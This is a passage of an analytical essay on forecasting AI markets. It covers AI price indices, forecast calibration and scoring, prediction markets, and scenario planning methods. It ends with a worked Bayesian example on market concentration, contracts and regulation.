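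*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) presents an index of the list price of a fixed level of capability. The index fell by about 56% between January and December 2025, then rose by about 5% in the seven months to July 2026, a change too small to distinguish from zero. A forecast that extended the 2025 trend would have predicted a further fall of 40%. Half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano entered the data. When prices fall mainly through a few launches, several months without a launch can look like the end of the trend. Extending the pause would also have been a mistake, because OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by 80% on 30 July.

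Du places an earlier break in May 2024 and finds that flagship, mid-priced and economy models have followed sharply different paths. The OECD's figures look steadier. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) reported that the OECD's index had fallen by 80% in two years, close to the later pace, although the two periods overlap. Farmer and Lafond's data also include breaks, so the errors they measured reflect an average number of breaks. That average may be too low for a market where one launch can reset prices.

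Choosing the wrong measure can distort a forecast more than getting the trend wrong. Zhu found that the list prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because developers mostly launched better models instead of cutting the prices of old ones. The price of a fixed level of capability fell by 40% a year in Zhu's main estimate and by 59% in the highest. Over two years, these rates would leave prices at 87%, 36% or 17% of their starting level. All three figures describe the same market, but the 87% lies outside the 8–75% range.

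Small choices within a measure can also change its result. When Zhu left out six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into models' training data, the ranking of the models barely changed. But in one version of the calculation, the price index's annual fall shrank from 59% to 32%, because the index depends on how far apart the models are as well as on their order. Buyers who pay for finished work need a different measure, the price per completed task. Zhu could not establish that this price had fallen, and the OECD warns that it may even rise.

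Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Fortune (2026) reported a warning from Morgan Stanley that up to $300bn of bonds could be vulnerable if token prices were lower than expected. The bonds fund companies that build data centres before they have tenants. If lenders believe a forecast of high token prices, they fund more data centres, and the extra capacity pushes prices down. If they expect prices to collapse, they lend less, which keeps capacity scarce and supports prices.

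Some forecasts help to make themselves true. Moore's law predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, and chip companies treated it as a schedule. A prediction that one AI developer will pull ahead can likewise attract the money and staff the developer needs to do so. Conversely, if governments slow AI development because a forecast warned of dangerous progress, the forecast will look wrong even if it was sound. Forecasters can partly avoid this by making conditional claims, such as what will happen to prices if spending on data centres passes a stated amount. Readers can grade such a claim only if its condition is met.

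### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) gives each prediction a confidence level and explains that those with 90% confidence should come true nine times out of ten. Similarly, 80% ranges should contain the true value 80% of the time.

Participants in the AI Digest survey of what AI would achieve in 2025 could add 80% ranges to their forecasts. Epoch AI published the share of ranges that contained the result:

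| Question | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 87% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 87% |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 77% |
| Public concern about AI | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 70% |
| AI developers' revenue | 58% |

The average of 77% is only weak evidence of good calibration because it rests on seven outcomes. Revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected, and 47 of the 111 ranges for that question missed together, so they were not 111 separate tests. Fewer than two-fifths of the people who answered each question gave a usable range, and those who did may have thought harder than the rest. The survey gives some reason to widen ranges for revenue, but it doesn't show by how much.

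Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, so a score also has to reward forecasters for separating more likely events from less likely ones. If 30% of the events on a list happen, someone who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict which ones will. A better forecaster might sort the same list into events with a 10% chance and events with a 50% chance.

### Two ways to score a probability

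The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The logarithmic score, in the form where lower is better, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

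With either the Brier score or the logarithmic score, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If someone thinks an event has a 70% chance, forecasting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), whereas exaggerating to 100% gives 0.30. The scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is 4.6. Lowering the forecast to 0.1% hardly changes the Brier score but raises the logarithmic score to 6.9, and a forecast of 0% gets an infinite logarithmic penalty. The logarithmic score therefore suits decisions in which ruling out a real possibility would be disastrous.

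The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models in 2025. Three of these questions had a clear result, and the answer to each was yes:

| Rating | Median forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | 0.12 | 0.43 |
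| Average | | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Always saying 50% | | 0.25 | 0.69 |

By both scores, the 421 participants together did slightly worse than someone who answered 50% every time. But this result depends on one decision by OpenAI. If the company had not changed the chemical, biological and nuclear rating, the average Brier score would have been 0.12, and the same forecasts would have looked impressive.

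Even perfect forecasts could easily have scored this badly. If the true chances had been exactly 60%, 30% and 65%, all three events would have happened about 12% of the time. Forecasts like these would beat a constant 50% by only 0.024 on average, while the score on a single question typically varies by about 0.15. The expected advantage would reach twice its standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves the average, only after roughly 145 independent questions. These three questions weren't independent, because OpenAI set all the ratings and a single strong model could raise several of them.

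### Choosing a baseline

Always saying 50% is an easy baseline to beat when most events on a list are unlikely. A fairer baseline is the rate at which similar events have happened before or, for a growing quantity, the continued trend. The skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's. It is 0 for a forecast that matches the baseline and negative for one that does worse. For the three ratings, the skill score against the 50% baseline is –0.03 (1 – 0.2575/0.25).

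Extrapolating past growth has been a hard baseline to beat when forecasting AI revenue. Epoch AI fitted exponential curves to the past revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which explained 98–99% of the variation. It warned that its uncertainty ranges covered only statistical noise in the data, and that growth this fast often slows. Both companies expected slower growth than the curves implied, and Anthropic planned for its revenue to rise at most fourfold in 2026. Yet Anthropic took in about $33bn in the first nine months of 2026, about seven times the $4.7bn it had expected for all of 2025, so its plan would have been a much worse guide than its past growth.

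A fair comparison also needs forecasts made at the same time. The survey's participants forecast developers' revenue about a year ahead, and their median was too low by nearly half. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 13 people answered the same question (*What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported*, 2024). Shortly before the question closed, their estimate was $29.9bn, within 2% of the result. Most of the year's revenue announcements were public by then, so these forecasters may have been no more skilful than the survey's participants.

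### What prediction markets add

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents suggests traders put the probability at about 60%. Anyone who thinks the probability is higher can buy, which raises the price. Traders have a financial reason to be accurate. The forecast also changes as soon as news arrives, whereas a survey soon goes out of date.

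Prediction markets can work very well when many informed people trade. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* cites a Federal Reserve working paper on Kalshi, a regulated American market. On the day before every interest-rate meeting since 2022, Kalshi's prices had pointed to the decision the Federal Reserve then made. Most of the relevant news is out by then, so prices from months earlier would be a harder test.

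Few people trade on questions about AI competition. Asterisk (2026) reports that about 90% of trading on Kalshi is on sport, and that over 80% on its rival Polymarket is on sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections. A market on whether OpenAI would have the third-best model at the end of January 2026 had 221 traders and $129,000 of trading when the data site Struct listed it. Its rules were exact and even settled ties by alphabetical order, but the market only covered a company's place on one public leaderboard at noon on one day.

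When trading is thin, a single order can move the price a long way, and nobody can earn enough from correcting a wrong price to justify much research. An analysis by the trade publication Risk.net, *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use*, found patchy trading and outsize price movements in contracts on financial and economic events. Buyers of contracts on long-range questions must also tie up their money until the answer is known. If interest rates are 4% and the platform pays no interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in four years is worth only about 85 cents today.

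*Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) found that large errors were more common in markets that received less attention. It compared prices seven days before the end with the results in 679 of Polymarket's largest markets. The price was more than 25 percentage points off in about 11% of the most-watched quarter of markets and 29% of the others. Some of those prices may have been right, since even an event correctly priced at 60% ends at least 40 points from its price. Trading in the less-watched markets was also much more concentrated, equivalent to 10–23 equal-sized traders instead of more than 70. Most questions about AI would get far less attention than even these markets, because the sample includes only the platform's busiest ones.

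More trading doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites an analysis by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 American elections. PredictIt, a small platform that had long capped each position at $850, was right 93% of the time, compared with 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket, which had by far the most trading. Differences in the questions each platform offered could explain part of the gap. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices on political questions tend to sit too close to 50%, so an event priced at 70 cents happens more than 70% of the time. The size of the distortion varies with the subject and the time left, so a correction that works for elections may not work for AI.

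People with inside information make prices more accurate but can reduce trading, because traders who expect to face them demand better prices or leave. Dubach describes a suspected Google insider who won 22 of 23 bets on Polymarket and made more than $1m in under a day. Insider trading is a particular risk for questions about AI releases, because hundreds of employees may know the release dates and test results in advance.

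Questions on forecasting sites without money at stake can have just as few participants. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025) at one point showed a "community prediction" of 82.5% that came from two people.

### Questions to put to any forecast

A reader can judge most forecasts by asking exactly what outcome would count, by when, what probability the forecaster gives it, what baseline the forecast should be compared with, who made it, and what stake they have in the answer.

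Forecasting questions can be worded precisely. For example, Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, asked for the gap between the shares of American businesses using OpenAI and Anthropic in April 2026. The site would take the answer from Ramp's AI Index as first reported, ignoring later revisions, and it gave the April 2025 gap, 24.07 percentage points, as a starting point.

A forecaster's stake in the results matters even in a carefully run survey. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland decided how the 2025 questions resolved and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard. Three of his colleagues came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Those are strong results, but the project identified only staff who had agreed to be named.

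We can apply the questions to two claims about AI companies. Evans argues in *Ways to think about token pricing* that frontier models are moving towards being "commodity infrastructure", with all the value in the products that others build on them. In Understanding AI's list, the journalist Timothy B. Lee predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will both reach their 2026 revenue goals.

| Question | Evans | Lee |
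|---|---|---|
| What exactly would count? | No threshold for prices, margins or share of value | Revenue of $30bn for OpenAI and $15bn for Anthropic |
| By when? | As the shortage of computing eases | The end of 2026 |
| With what probability? | None | 80% |
| Against which baseline? | Mobile networks and other industries, which he says can't predict the outcome | 2025 revenue, which would have to grow 2.3-fold and 3.2-fold |
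| From whom? | An independent technology analyst | A journalist who covers AI |
| With what stake? | A reputation for a view he has argued before | A reputation, with his own newsletter keeping the record |

Lee's forecast is easy to grade. Anthropic's revenue passed $15bn in the first half of the year, and OpenAI's has probably passed $30bn, since its annualised revenue was approaching $70bn by the autumn. If it has, Lee's Brier score is 0.04. But the forecast wasn't very bold, because after the nearly fivefold growth of 2025, both companies could slow down a great deal and still reach their goals. It also didn't cover profits.

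Evans addresses the more important question and admits that nobody can know the answer yet. He compares detailed models of the market to a five-year forecast for broadband made in 1998. He argues that any outcome other than commodity infrastructure requires something to change. This is useful for organising the possibilities, but the industry changes every few months, so readers need to know how likely he thinks such a change is.

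His claim could be scored if he added a figure and a date, for example a 70% chance that Anthropic's gross margin will be below 50% in 2029. The baseline would be that the margin stays near its early-2026 level of 85%. He would have to say which costs to include, because he cites reports of 40–50% margins on running models, well below what Anthropic's prospectus implies. A low margin would not show who had captured the value, so he would also need to forecast the profits of companies that build on the models.

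## How to build and test scenarios

Evans describes AI models as commodity infrastructure but gives no date or probability, which makes the description closer to a scenario than to a forecast. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, not necessarily the most likely one. Planners normally prepare scenarios in sets, as alternatives to one another, and *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) includes this in its definition. A forecaster tries to say what will happen or how likely it is, while a scenario planner asks which decisions would still make sense in each of several futures.

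Pierre Wack, who ran scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, made the best-known case for the method. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually reasonably accurate. Forecasters mostly assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail when conditions change, which is when an accurate forecast would be most useful. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was for the American economy to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack chose examples of failure, though, and the economist whose records he used had found that the same forecasters did well for more than half of the period since 1970.

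### The method step by step

The planner first identifies the decision the scenarios will inform and how far ahead they should look. A company considering a four-year contract with an AI developer needs scenarios that run to about 2030 and cover prices and suppliers, but it can leave out most of AI's possible effects on warfare. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, advise looking somewhat beyond the company's usual planning horizon and current lines of business.

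The next step is to list the forces that could affect the decision, separating those whose effects are already on their way from those that are still uncertain. Wack called the first group predetermined elements. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can say that the water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad a few days later. The data centres that AI developers have already contracted for are a rough equivalent, because much of that capacity will open whether or not customers need it.

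Sorting the forces can take real research. In 1970 Wack's team at Shell's French company combined two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether France would liberalise its oil market. The four resulting scenarios suggested only obvious and conflicting strategies. A later set for the whole company was internally consistent and covered a wide range, but managers still couldn't use it. The planners then studied each oil-producing country's interests. They found that no country had both large reserves and the ability to spend much more oil revenue productively, so the countries with the most oil would have good reason to leave it in the ground. A sharp price rise, which had looked uncertain, now looked almost inevitable, though its timing and the response to it remained uncertain.

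The planner keeps a few of the remaining uncertainties, those that matter most to the decision. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses two: advances in AI and trends in talent. The British government's first set of AI scenarios, which officials and more than 70 experts made in 2023, used five: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics.

Five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each give 32 possible scenarios (2⁵). Checking each scenario for consistency would be slow, so the British team compared outcomes two at a time, a technique called morphological analysis. There are ten pairs of uncertainties and four combinations of outcomes within each pair, so the method takes 40 comparisons. Ruling out one combination removes eight of the 32 scenarios. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes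 the method and updates the set, 13 scenarios remained after the comparisons. The experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. Because they chose for variety, the number of scenarios that end badly doesn't indicate how likely a bad ending is.

Planners should reject a combination of outcomes only for a reason that someone could check, because it is easy to discard too much at this stage. For example, "one developer is two years ahead of everyone" and "open-weight models match the best closed ones" are inconsistent unless that developer publishes its weights. But a panel that assumed falling prices meant falling revenue would have ruled out what happened on OpenRouter in 2026, when spending soared as the price per token collapsed.

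The planner then chooses indicators, which are events or numbers that would favour one scenario over another. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US armed forces, had 15 experts review about 100 signals every quarter and cut them to the 20 or 30 most relevant. According to Schoemaker and Phadnis, these reviews alerted the agency to slowing commercial use of radio tags early enough to adjust its plans. They add that a signal that fits none of the scenarios may be the most valuable, since it suggests that the set of scenarios is wrong.

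Finally, the planner tests each possible decision in every scenario. Some decisions make sense in all of them. When a decision makes sense in only one, it may be worth taking an option, which is a small commitment now that keeps a larger one possible later. For example, a company unsure of demand can build a factory in stages. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a chemical producer that tested its Asian supply chain against four scenarios in about 2011. By mid-2014, the projects that suited most of the scenarios were going smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one. This is weak evidence for the method, because the managers had given priority to the projects that suited most of the scenarios.

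In 1973, when Shell's planners already considered an oil shock certain, they wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which it came five or 15 years late. They didn't believe either one, but they wanted to measure how much the company would regret preparing for a shock that didn't arrive on time.

### Whether anyone acts on them

In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top managers two families of scenarios. In one, an oil supply disruption came in 1975 (the real one came in the autumn of 1973). In the other, the world avoided a disruption. One scenario in this second family required what the planners called three miracles: huge oil discoveries in every region at once, producers willing to sell as much as their customers wanted, and no emergency that called for spare capacity. The presentation impressed the managers, but over the following months Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's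 critical decision centres were acting on it.

Schoemaker and Phadnis are harsher about Shell's first scenarios, which they say the company ignored because a small group of planners in London wrote them without involving enough senior leaders. Later scenarios influenced the company more but may have shown less foresight. The magazine strategy+business notes that Shell still made some extremely costly failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s, and that most companies struggle to turn scenarios into decisions.

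A scenario for a distant year gives managers nothing to watch in the meantime. To address this, Scoblic and Tetlock, a psychologist known for running forecasting tournaments, proposed combining scenarios with short-term forecasts in *A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 essay in Foreign Affairs. They reasoned that scenarios are often too broad to act on, while a question precise enough to score is usually too narrow to matter much by itself. So they would write the scenarios first, then give forecasters clusters of short-term questions whose answers would favour one scenario over another.

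Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) illustrates the idea with the COVID-19 pandemic. In one scenario, governments soon control the virus and life returns to normal, while in another the pandemic lasts for years and reverses globalisation. No president or chief executive can prepare fully for both, but forecasters can answer questions about the next few months that help show which is more likely. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a simplified version of this approach on its forecasting site, Foretell. CSET's *Future Indices* explains that an idea such as "U.S.-China tensions" has to be broken down into metrics that can be observed and forecast.

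The choice of questions matters more than their number. Twenty questions whose answers would be the same in every scenario don't help distinguish the scenarios. A planner who already favors one scenario when writing the questions will tend to pick those that confirm it.

### What experiments have found

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one even though every added detail makes it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the second group's average estimate was 0.47%, while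 the first group's was 0.14%. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

The effect is a serious problem for long scenarios. If a scenario has ten independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 35% (0.9¹⁰). A reader who finds each detail convincing will probably think the chance is much higher.

Some scenario users reply that they never meant the stories as predictions. Harvard Business Review (2013) made this point about Shell, and Wack said his real target was managers' mental picture of the world. Schoemaker instead accepts that stories exploit the conjunction fallacy, but thinks this can be useful. People are usually too confident about the future they expect, and a vivid account of a different one may reduce that overconfidence. His *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) reported two experiments on how scenarios affected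 people's confidence ranges and two on whether their beliefs were coherent. MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins and market shares after working with scenarios.

Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996). Their 186 participants read no scenarios, one or two, then forecast a quantity such as the world's population or Chicago's murder rate over the next 50 years. Reading any kind of scenario made people more confident, and reading two did not reduce the effect. Kuhn and Sniezek's result is favoured by their use of a control group, which Schoemaker did not have. But Schoemaker's students chose strategic issues they knew something about, which is closer to how companies use the method.

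Schoemaker also mentions in *Scenario Planning* (1995) that the technique can backfire. People who had to think of reasons for extreme outcomes sometimes narrowed their ranges because they didn't believe their own reasons. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* reports that people who came up with several explanations of an event were more willing to put off acting and look for information, but some also felt they needed no more data because they already had several good explanations.

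Results from students forecasting murder rates are a poor guide to how executives invest real money. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments run during planning workshops at American transport agencies. The participants included freight company executives and government planners, and the agencies intended to use their advice. Before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each of about 15 investments, such as roads, railway lines and port facilities, and how confident they were. The researchers randomly assigned the experts, within each type of organisation, to one scenario each, set 30 years ahead. The experts read the scenario, watched a video about it and discussed its implications. They then divided 100 points among the investments according to their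 usefulness and vetoed one to three as wasteful. In the afternoon, they saw how every investment had fared in all the scenarios and answered the original questions again.

| | State transport department | Ocean port |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers, before and after | 343 | 285 |
| Share in which the advice or the confidence changed | 55% | 69% |
| Overall confidence | No significant change | 0.811 before, 0.814 after |

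These experts became more favourable to an investment if it had proved useful in their assigned scenario and less favourable if it had not. Scenarios did not make them more or less confident overall. At the transport department, the share of answers in favour of investing fell from 80% to 73%. After seeing several scenarios, the experts also preferred more flexible ways of making the investments.

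The workshops had no control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. Some people would presumably have changed an answer within a few days anyway, so the 55% and 69% overstate the scenarios' effect. The experiment also doesn't show that the new advice was better, which nobody will know for decades. Opinions followed the assigned story, so scenarios can change experts' minds, but whoever writes them can influence which way. A firm that reads only one scenario, even a good one, is therefore taking a risk.

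Scenarios aren't predictions, so it's unfair to grade a single story as if it were a forecast. Whether companies that use scenarios make better decisions is a separate question. Phadnis and colleagues found one study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful companies may just have more time and money for planning.

### Published scenarios for AI

Several organisations have published scenarios for AI up to about 2030, and most leave out something that matters for forecasting the market.

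*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four scenarios that differ only in how capable AI becomes, with progress stalling, slowing, continuing or accelerating. The paper illustrates them with the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. If progress stalls, that length doubles from its late-2025 level to four hours and then stops growing. If progress slows, with each doubling taking 30% longer than the one before, the length reaches two days in 2030. It reaches 24 days if the existing pace continues, and more than a month if each doubling comes 10% faster than the one before. The paper assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly expected something between slower and continued progress, though they considered a wide range plausible.

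The stalling path was already out of date for software when the OECD published it in February 2026. The paper's evidence ends in October 2025, and by February METR had measured tasks of about 12 hours. The path could still describe slower-moving skills such as controlling robots. But a company that tested its plans for software against the full set of scenarios would have been preparing for one that could happen only if AI got worse.

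The Government Office for Science varies six things: capability, distribution (how many companies and countries compete, and how accessible their models are), security, adoption, the loss of jobs and international cooperation. Its five scenarios say more about market structure than the OECD's do:

| Scenario | Progress | Distribution score (5 = most open competition) | The market in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
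| Slow Burn | Slows | 3 | Competition on price after a market correction in 2028 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 5 | Many companies compete, and open models nearly match closed ones |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | Several American companies lead |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 1 | Two American companies hold nearly all the market, and open models are 18 months behind |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | 2 | A partnership between the US government and leading companies controls access |

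Both scenarios with slow progress have fairly open competition. That fits the prediction of thin margins in *Up the Stack*, but the set has no scenario in which progress slows and a few sellers still keep their customers, and none in which AI research speeds up at many companies at once. Anyone deciding on competition policy would want to add both.

The Government Office for Science leaves British government action out of its five scenarios so that officials can test policies against a common background. It generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, but acknowledges that law or public opposition could prevent this. It did not set out to estimate how likely each scenario is, yet its key findings include a forecast that the frontier market will remain highly concentrated, which suggests the Open Frontier scenario is less likely. A reader who skipped the findings would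 give all five scenarios equal weight.

Users can narrow a set of scenarios further without meaning to. Britain's health department assumed that AI would be highly capable and tested its plans against only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. This saved work but left out the scenario with the strongest open models, in which a hospital could run a good model itself and depend much less on a foreign supplier.

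In a 2023 article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, the economist Anton Korinek set out three scenarios that differ in when AI will be able to do everything people can do: within about five years, within about 20, or not in the foreseeable future. He and Donghyun Suh then built a mathematical model of the effect on wages. If there are always harder tasks that only people can do, wages can keep rising. If AI can eventually do every task, wages collapse, and they may start to fall before then if automation spreads faster than investment in machines and buildings. Korinek and Suh assume competitive markets, so their scenarios don't address who would earn the profits from AI.

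*AI 2027* is mainly one detailed story that branches near the end, depending on whether the leading company slows down. Most of what comes before the branch is fixed, including that company's lead over its rivals, so companies can't use the story to plan for a market where the leaders stay level. The detail made it possible to check the story's predictions against events, but it may also lead readers to overestimate how likely the story is.

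In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe five more scenarios, ranging from a plateau in capabilities to much faster change. These sets should not all be counted as separate confirmations of the same range, because Hobbs and Korinek both advised on or reviewed the British scenarios, and the OECD and British teams both relied on METR's task lengths.

### A worked example to 2030

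None of these sets includes probabilities, but a company choosing between contracts needs at least rough ones. The probabilities in this example are invented to show the method. It has three outcomes for the end of 2030:

- **A leader pulls away:** one developer's best model, released or not, is at least a year ahead of everyone else's.
- **Customers are locked in:** nobody has such a lead, but the three largest developers together keep a gross margin of at least 50%.
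- **Margins are thin:** nobody has such a lead, and that gross margin is below 50%.

Every possible result falls into exactly one of these scenarios, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. The labels are less exact than the definitions. For example, if chips were still scarce in 2030, margins could be high and the outcome would be labeled lock-in, even though customers were free to leave.

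Suppose there is a 30% chance that a leader pulls away and, if none does, a 60% chance that customers are locked in. The chance of lock-in is then 42% (0.7 × 0.6), which leaves 28% for thin margins. Splitting the problem this way shows where people disagree. Two analysts might both give thin margins a 28% chance, one because she expects a breakaway and the other because he expects lock-in, so they should watch for different evidence.

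Suppose the open-weight lag widens to nine months, measured as a daily average over the last quarter of 2027 so that one late release doesn't decide the result. This event has a 60% chance if one leader is pulling away, since that leader would probably leave open models behind too, compared with 30% under lock-in and 10% under thin margins. Bayes' rule gives each outcome's new probability by multiplying its old probability by the chance of the event under that outcome, then dividing by the sum of these products across all outcomes.

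| Outcome | Before | Chance of a nine-month lag | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader pulls away | 30% | 60% | 18.0% | 54% |
| Customers are locked in | 42% | 30% | 12.6% | 38% |
| Margins are thin | 28% | 10% | 2.8% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | | 33.4% | 100% |

A lag that stays below nine months is also evidence. The same calculation with chances of 40%, 70% and 90% reduces the probability of a breakaway to 18% and raises that of thin margins to 38%. Forecasters who update only after dramatic events will gradually assign too much probability to the dramatic scenario.

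The total of 33.4% is itself a forecast of the chance of a nine-month lag, implied by the other numbers. Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal can therefore be useful before 2027 is over. If forecasters with a good record put the chance at 60%, and the company trusts them, it can average the two sets of updated probabilities, using weights of 60% and 40%. That gives about 40% for a breakaway, 40% for lock-in and 20% for thin margins.

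The result depends heavily on why the lag might widen. The American measures that led Parekh to expect a nine-month lag could hold back Chinese open-weight developers in any of the three outcomes. If those measures make the chances of such a lag 70%, 60% and 50% in the three outcomes, observing one hardly changes the outcomes' probabilities, which become 35%, 42% and 23%. The company should therefore settle these chances before the event, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose the explanation that suits the scenario it already prefers.

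Other indicators can separate the outcomes that the lag does not. Their chances are also invented:

| Event by the end of 2028 | If a leader pulls away | If customers are locked in | If margins are thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer leads all others by at least 10 points on Epoch AI's index for six months | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| The largest model developer reports a gross margin below 50% for a full year | 10% | 10% | 60% |
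| More than a fifth of a fixed group of large customers change their main developer within a year | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| A frontier developer stops training new frontier models | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Ten points is about eight and a half months of progress at the usual rate. The index covers mostly public models, so a leader that kept its best work for internal use could widen its lead without triggering the first indicator. The last indicator would make headlines but is a poor guide, since a developer might give up either because it couldn't keep pace or because nobody was making money.

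Indicators can also point in different directions. If the lag reached nine months and the largest developer's gross margin then fell below 50%, the probabilities would become 38% for a breakaway, 27% for lock-in and 35% for thin margins. This assumes that, within each outcome, neither event makes the other more or less likely. The assumption can fail when events share a cause. For example, a serious chip shortage could both widen the lag and keep margins high, and counting these as separate evidence would make the company too confident.

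### Three decisions tested

**A long supply contract.** Suppose a company uses AI that costs $10m a year at today's prices, and a developer offers 25% off for a four-year commitment. If a leader pulls away, market prices stay flat. They fall by 10% a year if customers are locked in and by 40% a year if margins are thin. The company could also sign for two years at the same discount and then pay market prices. Its total costs over four years, again with invented numbers, would be:

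| Outcome | No contract | Two years, then market prices | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader pulls away | $40.0m | $35.0m | $30.0m |
| Customers are locked in | $34.4m | $30.4m | $30.0m |
| Margins are thin | $21.8m | $20.8m | $30.0m |
| Average at 30%, 42% and 28% | $32.5m | $29.1m | $30.0m |

The two-year contract beats having no contract in all three outcomes, so it is close to what Schoemaker and Phadnis call a no-regret move. The four-year contract costs $8.2m more than no contract if margins turn out thin. But if the lag widened to nine months before the company chose, and the probabilities became 54%, 38% and 8%, the four-year contract would be cheaper on average than the two-year one, at $30.0m against $32.1m. The lag is worth watching because it could change the decision. A seller would probably offer a smaller discount for a shorter commitment, and if the two-year discount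 were 20%, the two contracts would cost about the same on average at the original probabilities.

The company also faces risks besides price. If it has signed with a developer that falls behind, it has a cheap contract for an inferior model, and another developer that pulls ahead may stop selling its best model. A right to the supplier's newest models would help with neither problem, but a right to leave if the supplier fell six months behind would deal with the first.

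A government could adopt a competition rule requiring developers to let customers take their conversation history, instructions and agents' records to a rival in a standard format, as *Up the Stack* recommends. The rule is most valuable if customers would otherwise be locked in. If margins are thin, it changes little because customers already switch, but it also does little harm. If one developer gets far ahead, customers can take their records but have no comparable rival to move to. The government would then need something stronger, such as a duty on the leader to sell access on fair terms, which is closer to the public-utility treatment that Vipra and Korinek wanted regulators to consider.

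It is better to act early on portability, because developers can adopt a common format more cheaply before customers have built years of work around incompatible ones. A duty to sell access is better kept as an option, because imposing it today would burden companies that may never have a large lead. A legislature could give a regulator the power now but allow its use only after a stated trigger, such as a one-year lead confirmed by independent evaluators.

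A government might require the few companies that train the largest models to test them for dangerous abilities and submit to inspection. If customers are locked in to a few suppliers, inspectors have few companies to visit, and those companies can afford the work. If one company pulls far ahead of the others, inspectors have even fewer to visit, but that company might use its most capable model only for its own research. A rule that applies only when a model goes on sale would miss that model, so the rule would have to cover internal use too.

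Rules for a few developers are weakest if margins are thin because open-weight models have nearly caught up. Many companies could then adapt and run a dangerous model, and users could remove its safeguards. In Open Frontier, the British scenario closest to this outcome, investment cutbacks also limit safety research. Even in more concentrated markets, the protection is temporary because open models eventually gain the abilities that regulators tested for in closed ones. In Transformation Economy, that takes about 18 months, so the rules would give hospitals, banks and software companies roughly that long to prepare. In a market like the one in late 2026, they would have about three to seven months. Fixing software flaws faster would help under all three outcomes, however many companies build the models.
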